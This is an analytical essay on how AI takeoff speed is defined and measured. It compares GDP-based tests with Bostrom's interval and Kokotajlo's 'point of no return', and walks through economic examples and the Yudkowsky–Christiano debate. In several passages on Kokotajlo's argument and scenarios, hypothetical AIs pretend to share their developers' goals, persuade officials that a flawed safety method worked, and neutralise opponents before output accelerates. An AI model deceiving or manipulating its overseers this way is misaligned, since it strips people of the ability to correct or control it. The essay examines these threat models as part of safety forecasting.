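Suppose people spend $100 on a basket containing $50 of software and $50 of nursing care, and always want the two in the same proportions. If AI makes software ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55 and $100 buys 1.82 baskets, so output rises by 82%. If software then becomes another thousand times cheaper, the basket costs $50.005 and $100 buys almost exactly two, so output rises by only another 10%. Advances in software alone could never double output, so they could never meet Christiano's test for either a slow or a fast takeoff.

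John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, explains in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) how measured growth depends on the choice of prices. In his example, an economy produces three units each of apples and brass, at $1 per unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents and raises its production to 15 units, while apples are unaffected. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but rises by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones.

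Wentworth argues that published GDP figures generally use recent prices, and so mostly track the goods that technology has changed least. American output has risen only about sixfold since 1960, yet he guesses a modern laptop or smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income then. In *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024), he adds that all the digital electronics produced before about 2004 were worth almost nothing at 2024 prices.

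He used to consider the smoothness of past growth strong evidence against a sudden AI takeoff, but now thinks it is almost no evidence. After a huge jump in AI, statisticians would recalculate growth at the new prices. Goods that AI had not made cheap, such as old master paintings, would then dominate the total.

Several replies to *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* dispute parts of this. One points out that many countries now use chain-weighting, which updates the prices every year instead of using a single base year. The United States adopted it in 1996, partly because computer prices were falling so fast. The American method takes the geometric mean of growth at the old and new prices, so output in the example would roughly double. Wentworth mentioned chain-weighting in the essay and thinks his conclusion still holds over long periods.

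Whether output statistics miss progress in software depends on what people buy as prices fall. Suppose people spend half their income on software however cheap it becomes. Under chain-weighting, the first tenfold fall in price raises output about 3.2-fold, and the next thousandfold fall raises it another 32-fold, so the statistics would show an enormous boom. They would miss the progress only if people had little use for more software and spent the money they saved on other things.

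Some of Wentworth's critics think the low weight is correct in that case. One argued that people used transistors to plan Moon missions in 1960 and now use them to watch short videos, so an extra transistor is worth less. Wentworth replied that a measure of benefit to consumers need not be a good basis for predicting AI. His reply seems right for a definition of takeoff, because a thousandfold improvement in software could change who controls the world even if consumers would pay very little for it.

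The commenter who made the point about transistors also imagines a pill that gives people 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, its high early price makes output soar as more people buy it. If a company sells it for almost nothing from the first day, it adds little to output, and the collapse of the healthcare industry might even make output fall. The commenter concludes that growth is a reasonable measure of progress only when people adopt and improve technologies gradually, so the measure has a slow takeoff "built in as an assumption."

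### New goods after full automation

The economist Philip Trammell shows that growth could remain slow even if AI automated everything. In his example, the slow part of the economy is a new product that AI itself makes possible. This differs from the familiar worry about bottlenecks, in which growth is slow because people still have to do some essential work.

At first the economy produces a single good, and output grows by 2% a year. Each time the quantity of this good doubles, people value one more unit half as much, so they never want to spend more on it in total. AI then automates all production and introduces a second good. An extra unit of the new good is worth the same to people however much they already have. Productivity grows by 30% a year for both goods, and people spend all the gains on the new one. After 14 years they spend about 66 times as much on it as on the old good.

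Then productivity stops growing for the new good and starts growing by 100% a year for the old one. The old good makes up only 1/67 of spending, so total output grows by 100% / 67, or about 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation. Without the new good, the economy would grow by 100% a year, but everyone would be worse off.

One critic replied that the surprising result comes from people's preferences, not from automation, so past growth is still a reasonable guide. He suggested that anyone interested in physical change should measure it directly, for example by energy use. Trammell himself would be surprised if this effect outweighed the boost from automation. His example shows that full automation doesn't guarantee fast measured growth, but it gives little reason to expect slow growth.

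### Delays between invention and use

Even a perfect measure of output would show the effects of AI only after people had put it to use. Buying equipment, retraining staff and redesigning work can reduce output before AI raises it.

Economic output becomes a worse guide to what AI can do as research accelerates, even if new systems take just as long to spread through the economy. Suppose they take five years. At the ordinary pace of research, output reflects systems that are five years behind the best ones. If research runs ten times as fast, output reflects systems that are behind by what would be 50 years of progress at the ordinary pace.

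Some delays could last indefinitely. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers a world where governments prevent the use of very capable AI tools in housing and medicine. The tools would not make everybody rich, but researchers could probably still use them for AI safety. The post therefore calls for a way to describe slow takeoffs without relying on growth. A commenter suggests looking for measures that would have shown computers replacing typists, a change that output growth did not reveal.

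Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about how much such barriers matter. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He thought output tends to return to trend after a disturbance, but that an AI able to build advanced nanotechnology could break from the trend with nothing to bring it back.

His explanation relies mostly on regulation. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change anything. Flawless machine translation wouldn't open borders to trade or migration either. He also expected the best prototypes to be far ahead of any product on sale. The company whose AI ended the world might have been able to use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would have needed a few more years to approve it.

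Christiano thought some governments might block new technology, but that the whole world was unlikely to. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines as places where AI could raise output. He also expected deployment delays to shrink as AI improved. He reasoned that weak AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be fast, so systems in between should take an intermediate time.

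He conceded that he would expect a hard takeoff if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly became willing or able. His forecast therefore depends on people using AI about as soon as it becomes useful.

In a review of his own post, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports another argument that Christiano later gave him. AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies can deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions exist. This seems plausible for software, since a company can update millions of users at once, but less so for robots or medicines, which need factories or clinical trials.

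Short delays in adoption favour Christiano's view only if they remain short compared with the time between improvements. If a system takes six months to spread and its successor takes two years to develop, output will rise before the successor exists. But if AI research accelerates until a much better system appears every month, the economy will stay about six systems behind.

Christiano and Yudkowsky considered a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before AI destroyed the world. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine, and said he would take such growth as a sign that Christiano was right if it was clearly caused by AI and not by a rebound from the pandemic. They had trouble agreeing on terms because Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended, and ordinary growth before then would fit both views.

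Christiano predicted that companies would invest trillions of dollars in AI and earn trillions from it before the end, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Investment has since risen much of the way to Christiano's figure. But world output has stayed on its old trend, and the investment boom is not yet evidence that AI can raise growth to 10%.

### Kokotajlo's point of no return

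Output could also accelerate before people lose control of AI and still give them little or no warning. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), argues that the timing of growth has only a loose connection to the event that matters most. His argument has five steps:

1. The event to forecast is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It may come years before an AI takes over, and may be a gradual process.
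2. Faster growth would be an effect of more capable AI. Kokotajlo thinks other causes, such as fusion power or space mining, are very unlikely to produce it within 20 years.
3. The point of no return would also be an effect of more capable AI, but perhaps of different capabilities.
4. Each effect follows the capabilities that cause it after a delay, and the two delays may differ.
5. The two events would therefore come at about the same time only if the capabilities were closely related and the delays were similar. Anyone who expects this needs to give a reason.

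How quickly firms adopt AI can determine whether growth accelerates before or after a point of no return, even if the technology is the same. As an invented example, suppose AI gains the abilities needed for rapid growth in 2032 and those needed to cause a point of no return in 2034, and the point of no return comes a year later, in 2035. If firms take five years to adopt AI, growth accelerates in 2037, two years after the point of no return. If they take one year, growth accelerates in 2033, two years before it.

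The first four steps are hard to dispute, and together they show that either event could come first. Kokotajlo also makes the stronger claim that the point of no return will probably come first. To support that claim, he needs reasons to think that the point of no return requires less from AI than the other event does, or follows sooner.

Economic output can lag behind a takeoff partly because new abilities usually appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. An AI has to be cheaper than ordinary workers to replace them, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for a single brilliant adviser. Kokotajlo also thinks that conquest can take less time than building factories and designing new products, and notes that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

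Kokotajlo argues that a misaligned AI would only have to neutralise the people trying to stop it, so it might not need to conquer anything. For example, a system built with a faulty safety method could persuade officials that the method had worked and that its critics were too cautious, which many respected people would probably be saying already. A company or government that dismissed the risks could also use weaker AI tools to win the argument, or persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on a response.

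Other routes on his list depend on what people do with the technology. Rival powers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, so output would stay on trend while research accelerated. Or research tools might improve so quickly that a dangerous system appeared before firms had deployed the first system capable of raising growth. Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree about this last possibility, that AI will improve faster than firms deploy it.

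Kokotajlo then presents a dilemma. If AI gains all the strategically important skills together, it will go from doing little to doing almost everything, and growth will come too late to be informative. If it gains them separately, we can't assume that the skills needed for growth will come before the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against relying on output alone. But it doesn't rule out a middle case, in which the skills are related loosely enough to arrive over several years but closely enough that growth usually comes first.

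Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so growth should rise at least somewhat before one happens. He replies that growth accelerates only once AI has automated an unusually large share of human work, say 30%, and that by then it might well have automated enough to make at least one point of no return possible.

By Davidson's lower estimate of the gains from automation, AI doing 30% of all tasks would multiply output by 1/(1 − 0.3), an increase of about 43%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 3.6 percentage points to annual growth, roughly doubling its present rate. Economists would notice the change, but Christiano's test would not detect it, because output would still take more than ten years to double.

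### The colonial precedent

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent for power shifting before economic growth accelerates. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and indirectly controlled many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia. He thinks the rest of the world had by then lost most of its chance to prevent European dominance. But the industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and he puts the start of very rapid growth in world output around 1850.

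Christiano has suggested that a slow takeoff would run at 10 to 100 times the speed of the industrial revolution. At that speed, the equivalent of the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years. Even a slow takeoff in his sense could therefore include a period of that length in which people had already lost control but output still looked normal.

The analogy has weaknesses, some of which Kokotajlo acknowledges. Europeans made their early conquests with ships, guns and navigation, not with the steam engines that later raised output. He suggests that computers and the internet might be today's equivalent of those earlier technologies, and AI the equivalent of steam. In that case, the conquests might correspond to the rise of large technology companies, which has already happened, and we could learn little from them about what AI will do before it raises growth.

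Whether conquest came before acceleration also depends on which trend one extends. The steepest fall in Christiano's list of doubling times, from 600 years to 200, came around 1600. Growth was still very slow by modern standards, but it had already sped up while Europeans were building their empires. Kokotajlo can answer that output was still following its long accelerating curve in 1700, so nobody watching it would have noticed anything unusual. The precedent shows that a lasting shift in power can come long before an obvious boom, but not how often this happens, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily.

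### Five conditions instead of growth

Since growth and the point of no return can come years apart, Kokotajlo proposes judging the speed of takeoff by conditions in the period leading up to the first major potential point of no return. A takeoff is slower to the extent that it meets five of them:

- **Warning shots:** AI causes smaller failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one.
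- **Heterogeneity:** the important AI systems differ from each other, instead of being adjusted copies of one model.
- **Risk awareness:** many more people are seriously worried about AI.
- **Multipolarity:** progress is spread over many projects instead of a few.
- **Craziness:** the world is changing quickly and strangely, and new technology has upset earlier expectations about strategy.

These conditions affect what people can do about a takeoff more directly than output does. A government that has seen several smaller failures is better prepared than one that has seen none, whether growth is 3% or 10%. If every important system is a copy of the same model, a flaw in that model could affect all of them at once. Multipolarity is related to the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky, but it is one condition among several and doesn't determine the speed of takeoff by itself.

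Kokotajlo's definition lists conditions but doesn't specify how to combine them. For example, it doesn't determine whether takeoff is slower in a future with many warning shots but only two leading projects, or in one with 50 projects and no warning shots. Some conditions may also matter in unexpected ways. Having many projects prevents one company from dominating, but makes it harder for all of them to agree to slow down.

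Forecasters would also have trouble identifying the period to judge. People might recognise a point of no return only years after passing it, or never agree that they had passed it. Output has the advantage that statistical agencies publish it regularly, so people who otherwise disagree can use it to settle a bet. Kokotajlo admits that his definition lacks precise criteria, but he would rather make a relevant definition precise than use a precise one that measures the wrong thing. He considers the market value of the leading AI projects a significantly better proxy than world output, since investors can respond to AI's expected effects before they occur.

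According to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Christiano was not persuaded and still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He also objected to the colonial precedent. Kokotajlo takes that objection seriously but has kept his position, and thinks most of the risk from AI comes from futures in which the point of no return comes before growth accelerates.

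## One future judged by several definitions

Kokotajlo's five conditions and Christiano's output test can give opposite results for the same future, and the other definitions can give results that differ from both. The table shows how five futures from the takeoff debate look on four measures. The people who described these futures left some numbers open, so two entries are based on assumptions that output in Hanson's economy doubles every four months and that superintelligence arrives a year after human-level AI in the third future.

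| Future | Who is ahead | Bostrom's interval | Pace of progress | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's economy of machine minds | nobody by much | over 11 years, between moderate and slow | about 60x, if technology keeps up with output | fast |
| Yudkowsky's single system | one project | hours to weeks, fast | enormous inside the project, 1x elsewhere | no takeoff |
| Superintelligence with 3% growth | could be either | 1 year, moderate | high in AI research, perhaps 1x elsewhere | no takeoff |
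| Kokotajlo's late boom | nobody by much | short, moderate or fast | rises for years, then explodes | fast |
| Kokotajlo's expensive AGI | one project | probably years, moderate | held back by bottlenecks | slow |

The second and third futures look identical in the output column, although everybody dies in one of them.

### Hanson's economy and Yudkowsky's single system

People describe Hanson both as expecting a slow takeoff and as expecting explosive growth, and both descriptions are fair. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the AI revolution he had in mind a "gradual affair", in which people build one technology on another over decades or centuries. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Hanson thinks growth will speed up because of whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model of a particular person's brain. In this scenario, no owner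 of emulations gets far ahead of the others, so there is no takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. But if output doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, which would take about 60 years at today's rate.

Bostrom's interval is awkward to apply here because an emulation is at human level on the day it first runs, and Hanson doesn't think of AGI as an invention that arrives at a particular moment. If we measure from the first emulation, count each emulation as one person, and assume their number doubles every four months, matching eight billion people takes 33 doublings, or 11 years. Strong superintelligence is well beyond that point. So even if the economy doubles within months, the takeoff can be closer to slow than to fast by Bostrom's definition.

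In Yudkowsky's future, by contrast, one system becomes superintelligent within hours or weeks, while output stays on trend until the end. Unless an AI consuming the solar system counts as a doubling of output, output never doubles within a year, so a definition based on doubling times puts the most extreme takeoff in the table in the same category as a world where AI has little effect.

### Superintelligence with ordinary growth

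Many economists think extremely rapid AI progress would lead to something close to the third future. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists what would happen to the American economy if AI progressed that fast by 2030. They predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to the institute's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They also expected roughly 10 million fewer jobs, and the richest tenth of people to own 80% of all wealth. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that they gave the rapid-progress scenario a 14% chance.

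The institute calls this a major increase in growth, and by economists' standards it is, since output would double in 20 years instead of 29. But growth would still be far below Barnett's threshold of 30%, so by his definition there would be no takeoff. The AI in the scenario need not be strongly superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, and the economists might have given a higher figure if it were.

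Growth can stay ordinary if some essential work still needs people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this for AI research, using ideas from the economics of automation. It distinguishes between efficiency, which gives more automated work from the same computers, and capability, which lets AI do more kinds of tasks. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, so people become the limiting factor and growth slows.

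The third row therefore assumes that AI automates nearly everything that matters in AI research, while the rest of the economy keeps tasks that AI can't do or isn't allowed to do. Without that much automation of research, AI wouldn't become superintelligent so soon. By Davidson's upper estimate, AI that does 10% of the economy's tasks can raise output by at most 37%, no matter how well it does them. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 1.6 percentage points to annual growth. If growth would otherwise have fallen to 1.4%, the total is 3%, which wouldn't look unusual on the output curve. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra writes that some people hold a similar view, that AGI is just the next innovation that lets the richest economies keep growing at 2% for a little longer, or perhaps half a point faster.

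GDP can also grow by 3% while the physical economy is booming. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast an industrial expansion of manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure, and say that GDP might not measure it well. They give the example of farming, which shrank to less than 1% of American GDP as its productivity rose, because people didn't want much more food when it got cheaper. A forecaster who counted factories could therefore see a takeoff in the third future even if its GDP growth didn't show one.

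### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo describes one future that is slow by his definition and fast by Christiano's, and another that is the other way round.

In the first scenario, new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI systems are already extremely profitable, research is visibly accelerating, and everybody is alarmed. There have been plenty of warning shots, and many projects have their own systems. Then somebody builds an AGI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. It can neutralise its opponents much faster than firms can deploy robots, so the point of no return passes while output is still growing normally. AI research speeds up enormously soon afterwards. By the time the self-driving cars and robots developed several years earlier are common enough to affect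 output, there are swarms of nanobots as well, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no intermediate period of 30% growth.

This takeoff meets all five of Kokotajlo's conditions, so he calls it slow. It is clearly fast by Christiano's test, because output rises by only about 13% in the four years before it quadruples in a single year.

The second scenario begins with a government that requisitions all the major computing centres in its country and hands them to a leading technology company. The company scales up existing designs and builds a human-level AGI. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects but better at science, poetry and predicting what people will do. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought. That is cheap for a government that wants a brilliant strategist, but a full working year would cost about $20 million, so almost nobody can use one to replace an employee.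 If a typical worker costs $50 an hour, the price has to fall 200-fold to match that, which takes nearly four years if it halves every six months.

The AGI is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and the point of no return soon passes. The economy then changes gradually, because the system is expensive, needs more computers and has to work around restrictions that the government believes are keeping it safe. Kokotajlo suggests that the AGI may have helped to persuade the government that they were enough. Output therefore doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Kokotajlo calls it fast because a single project took the world past the point of no return with little warning.

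Both scenarios pass the point of no return before output accelerates. Someone who watched only output would see growth of about 3% in each and couldn't tell them apart in time to affect the outcome. Kokotajlo accepts that his conditions probably correlate with a four-year doubling, though not very strongly. The scenarios show that the two definitions can give different answers, but not how often they would.

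### A close call: Davidson's doubling times

Even a single definition can be hard to apply. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give the median doubling time of world output in his simulations, counting backwards from the date when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of output | Equivalent yearly growth |
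|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

The slides don't apply Christiano's test to these figures, so this calculation is not Davidson's. It assumes that the growth rate rises exponentially between each date and the next, and that it continues at the last interval's pace after the final date. The first one-year doubling then begins about 22 months before full automation and ends 10 months before it. Output rises by 84% in the four years before that doubling begins. The first four-year doubling ends 19 months before full automation, three months after the one-year doubling has begun.

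Christiano calls a takeoff slow if a complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. Here the four-year doubling ends after the one-year doubling begins but nine months before it ends, so the takeoff is fast if "before" means before the one-year doubling begins and slow if it means before that doubling ends.

Only the first reading is workable, since the second would make every takeoff slow. Kokotajlo's paraphrase of the test removes the ambiguity by placing the four-year doubling "before the start of" the first one-year doubling. On this reading, Davidson's medians narrowly give a fast takeoff. If output five years before full automation doubled every 6.2 years instead of every 8.4, the takeoff would be slow. The takeoff is more clearly fast by the companion test, because output rises by only about 70% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling.

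One reason not to put much weight on so narrow a result is that the medians don't describe any single simulation. Open Philanthropy notes that it calculates each quantity's median separately, so the run with the median growth rate ten years before full automation may not be the run with the median rate one year before. It's quite possible that most individual runs would pass the test even though the medians, taken together, fail it.

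The second is that the model leaves out delays in adopting AI, so its growth rates are probably too high. A constant delay wouldn't change the verdict, because it would shift the whole output curve later without changing its shape. But Davidson thinks weaker AI may take longer to deploy than stronger AI. The effects on output would then arrive closer together, making the takeoff more clearly fast by Christiano's test. For example, if one system is ready in year 1 and takes three years to have its effect, while a much better one is ready in year 5 and takes one year, their effects come in years 4 and 6, so four years of progress reach the economy in two.

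By Bostrom's definition, the same takeoff is probably moderate, since Davidson expects the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year. According to the slides, the model contains no discontinuities, so in it, gradual improvement in AI produces a takeoff that only just counts as fast by Christiano's test.

### Forecasts that move with the definition

People's stated probabilities also depend on which definition they have in mind. In a 2021 discussion of Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance to a hard takeoff and 30% to a soft one. He then said he had been using the intuitive definition, and that his probability of a fast takeoff was more like 85% if the question was about doublings of world output. Changing the definition roughly halved his probability of a slow takeoff, from 30% to about 15%, although his expectations about AI were the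 same.

Yudkowsky explained why he found a slow takeoff in output so unlikely by pointing to a comment from Rob Bensinger, which he confirmed described his view. Bensinger wrote that many things would have to go right. AI would have to become capable enough to double the economy before it ends the world, but then take at least four years to become superintelligent. Researchers would have to build these intermediate systems, businesses would have to use them for a wide range of purposes, and regulators would have to allow this.

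Multiplying the chances of these conditions makes the outcome look too improbable, because the conditions aren't independent. A society in which businesses adopt AI eagerly, for example, is also likely to have permissive regulators. Six conditions with an 80% chance each would all hold only 26% of the time if they were independent. Bensinger's argument still explains the direction of Kokotajlo's shift, because a soft takeoff in the intuitive sense requires gradual progress and some time to react, whereas a slow takeoff in output also requires several years of successful business.

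The result of Christiano's test also depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives at the start of 2031 and world output begins a one-year doubling immediately afterwards, a four-year doubling must begin by the start of 2027 for the takeoff to count as slow. That is hard to believe with output growing by a little over 3% a year. Someone who moves their date for superintelligence from 2045 to 2031 should therefore become more confident of a fast takeoff by this test, even if their estimate of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence hasn't changed. The new date alone would give them no reason to change their view under Bostrom's definition, which depends on that time.

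Barnett reports that Christiano defines a fast takeoff as the negation of a slow one. Under a literal reading of this definition, an economy that grows by 3% forever has a fast takeoff, because no four-year doubling ever comes before a one-year doubling. Barnett's category of "no takeoff" avoids this absurd result, but a forecaster who gives a single probability for "fast" may or may not have included futures with no takeoff. A sceptic who expects little to happen and someone who expects the world to end next year could therefore both answer 95%.

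### Where the disagreement comes from

Changing any one of the five choices behind a definition can change whether the same future counts as fast or slow. Hanson's economy is a useful example because it is extreme in some respects and ordinary in others. The figures again assume that emulations double every four months.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | the leading project's advantage: no local takeoff | world output: fast |
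| Start | the first emulation: 11 years to match humanity | the millionth emulation: about 4 years |
| End | as many emulations as people: 11 years | a thousand times as many: about 14 years |
| Clock | one calendar year of the boom: 1 year | the same year in economic time: 60 years |
| Baseline | growth of 3%: a sharp break | Hanson's series of growth modes: the next one in the series |

The choice of what to measure causes the most trouble in the debate, and it is why Yudkowsky's single system and the superintelligence with 3% growth count as takeoffs in one column and not in another. Definitions differ on Kokotajlo's two scenarios because of their end points. He judges the period before the point of no return, while Christiano judges the period before a one-year doubling. The starting point mostly affects disputes about dates, such as whether AGI is already here.

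If two people describe the same future in the same detail but one calls it fast and the other slow, they only need to agree on a definition. Kokotajlo's move from 70% to 85% was likewise purely a matter of definition. People disagree about the world when they use the same definition and still give different probabilities. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, could both apply the four-year test, but they still disagreed about whether anyone would put weaker AI to profitable use in time.

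### Four questions in place of one

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, tries to solve the problem by splitting takeoff into separate questions. Each refers to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can, alone or together, do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. It summarises three familiar positions and a sceptic's like this:

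| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI's improvement of AI become explosive? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Will ability jump near high-level machine intelligence, even without self-improvement? | yes | no | no | no |
| How will the economy grow afterwards? | ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | doubling every few weeks or months | doubling every few years or more slowly |
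| Will many systems have comparable power? | no | yes | yes | yes |

Everyone here except Yudkowsky can be described as expecting a "slow" takeoff, but the other three disagree about most of the future. Christiano, like Yudkowsky, expects an explosion, and Hanson expects growth that a sceptic would find absurd.

Separating a jump from an explosion is particularly useful because either can happen without the other. A jump could come from adding a last missing part. An emulation that is 99% finished presumably has far less than 99% of a person's abilities, so finishing it could produce a sudden gain without any feedback. An explosion needs feedback, and it might begin only after a period of slower growth. It could also come from hardware, if AI designs better chips, which run more copies of AI to design still better chips. The post adds that better software and hardware might together produce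 an explosion that neither could sustain alone.

The four questions are less separate than the table suggests, because the answer to the first largely determines the answer to the third. The post assumes that if AI's abilities explode, economic growth will too. It allows for slow adoption and acknowledges that politics, regulation and rising costs in lagging industries deserve more attention, but superintelligence with 3% growth still doesn't fit naturally into its scheme. The four questions also leave out how many years pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. The post uses "takeoff speed" to mean how fast the economy grows once the technology has matured, which also differs from Christiano's test.

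The answer to the second question also depends on which quantity is measured. The post describes a hypothetical language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9% as it gets more computing power, exactly on trend. The better model can plan a year ahead instead of a day, so it can run a company where the old one could only write news articles. This is an enormous jump in usefulness but not in accuracy. The post treats intelligence, ability and economic usefulness as roughly one variable, which it describes as a simplification.

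### What one measure implies about another

The measures are logically independent, but people constantly argue from one to another. Many of these arguments work with a further premise, but people often leave it out.

The most common assumption is that a short takeoff will leave one project in charge. This requires the takeoff to be shorter than the project's lead over its rivals, as in Bostrom's comparison with past technology races. Even then, a rival that is three months behind reaches superintelligence three months after the leader, unless the leader prevents it. So a short takeoff gives the leader a period as the only superintelligent project, but to keep control it must use that period to stop its competitors, absorb them or get so far ahead that they no longer matter.

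*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* reaches a similar view with a different argument. In its model, speed does not directly affect concentration, since every project might accelerate equally. Speed matters indirectly, because rapid AI progress gives slower human institutions less time to react, and because a project may gain more by using its discoveries than by selling them.

The converse inference, from a monopoly to a short takeoff, is even weaker. One project could dominate AI for thirty years, and it might move more slowly without competitors. The inference requires assuming that the project can improve its AI quickly and wants to.

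Even when progress is gradual, only a few organisations can keep up if reaching the frontier costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A sudden jump favours concentration, at least at first, because one project presumably makes it before the others. How long its lead lasts depends on whether the others learn how it made the jump.

A short interval also doesn't guarantee a high pace multiplier. The multiplier is high only if the same improvement would have taken much longer at the earlier pace, which isn't true of an AI whose test scores were already doubling every month.

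Predicting rapid economic growth from AI's abilities requires assuming that people adopt AI quickly and that it can do every essential task. Inferring AI's abilities from rapid growth is much safer. If world output grew by 30% in a year and wasn't recovering from a disaster, very capable AI would be the obvious explanation. Rapid growth would therefore be good evidence that a takeoff had begun, but ordinary growth is poor evidence that it hasn't.

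A slow takeoff in output doesn't guarantee time to prepare either, though people infer that it does. Four years of rapid growth would get governments' attention, but that helps only if it comes before the point of no return. In Kokotajlo's second scenario, the economy takes four years to double, as Christiano's test requires, but by then the people who might have used those years to prepare have already lost.
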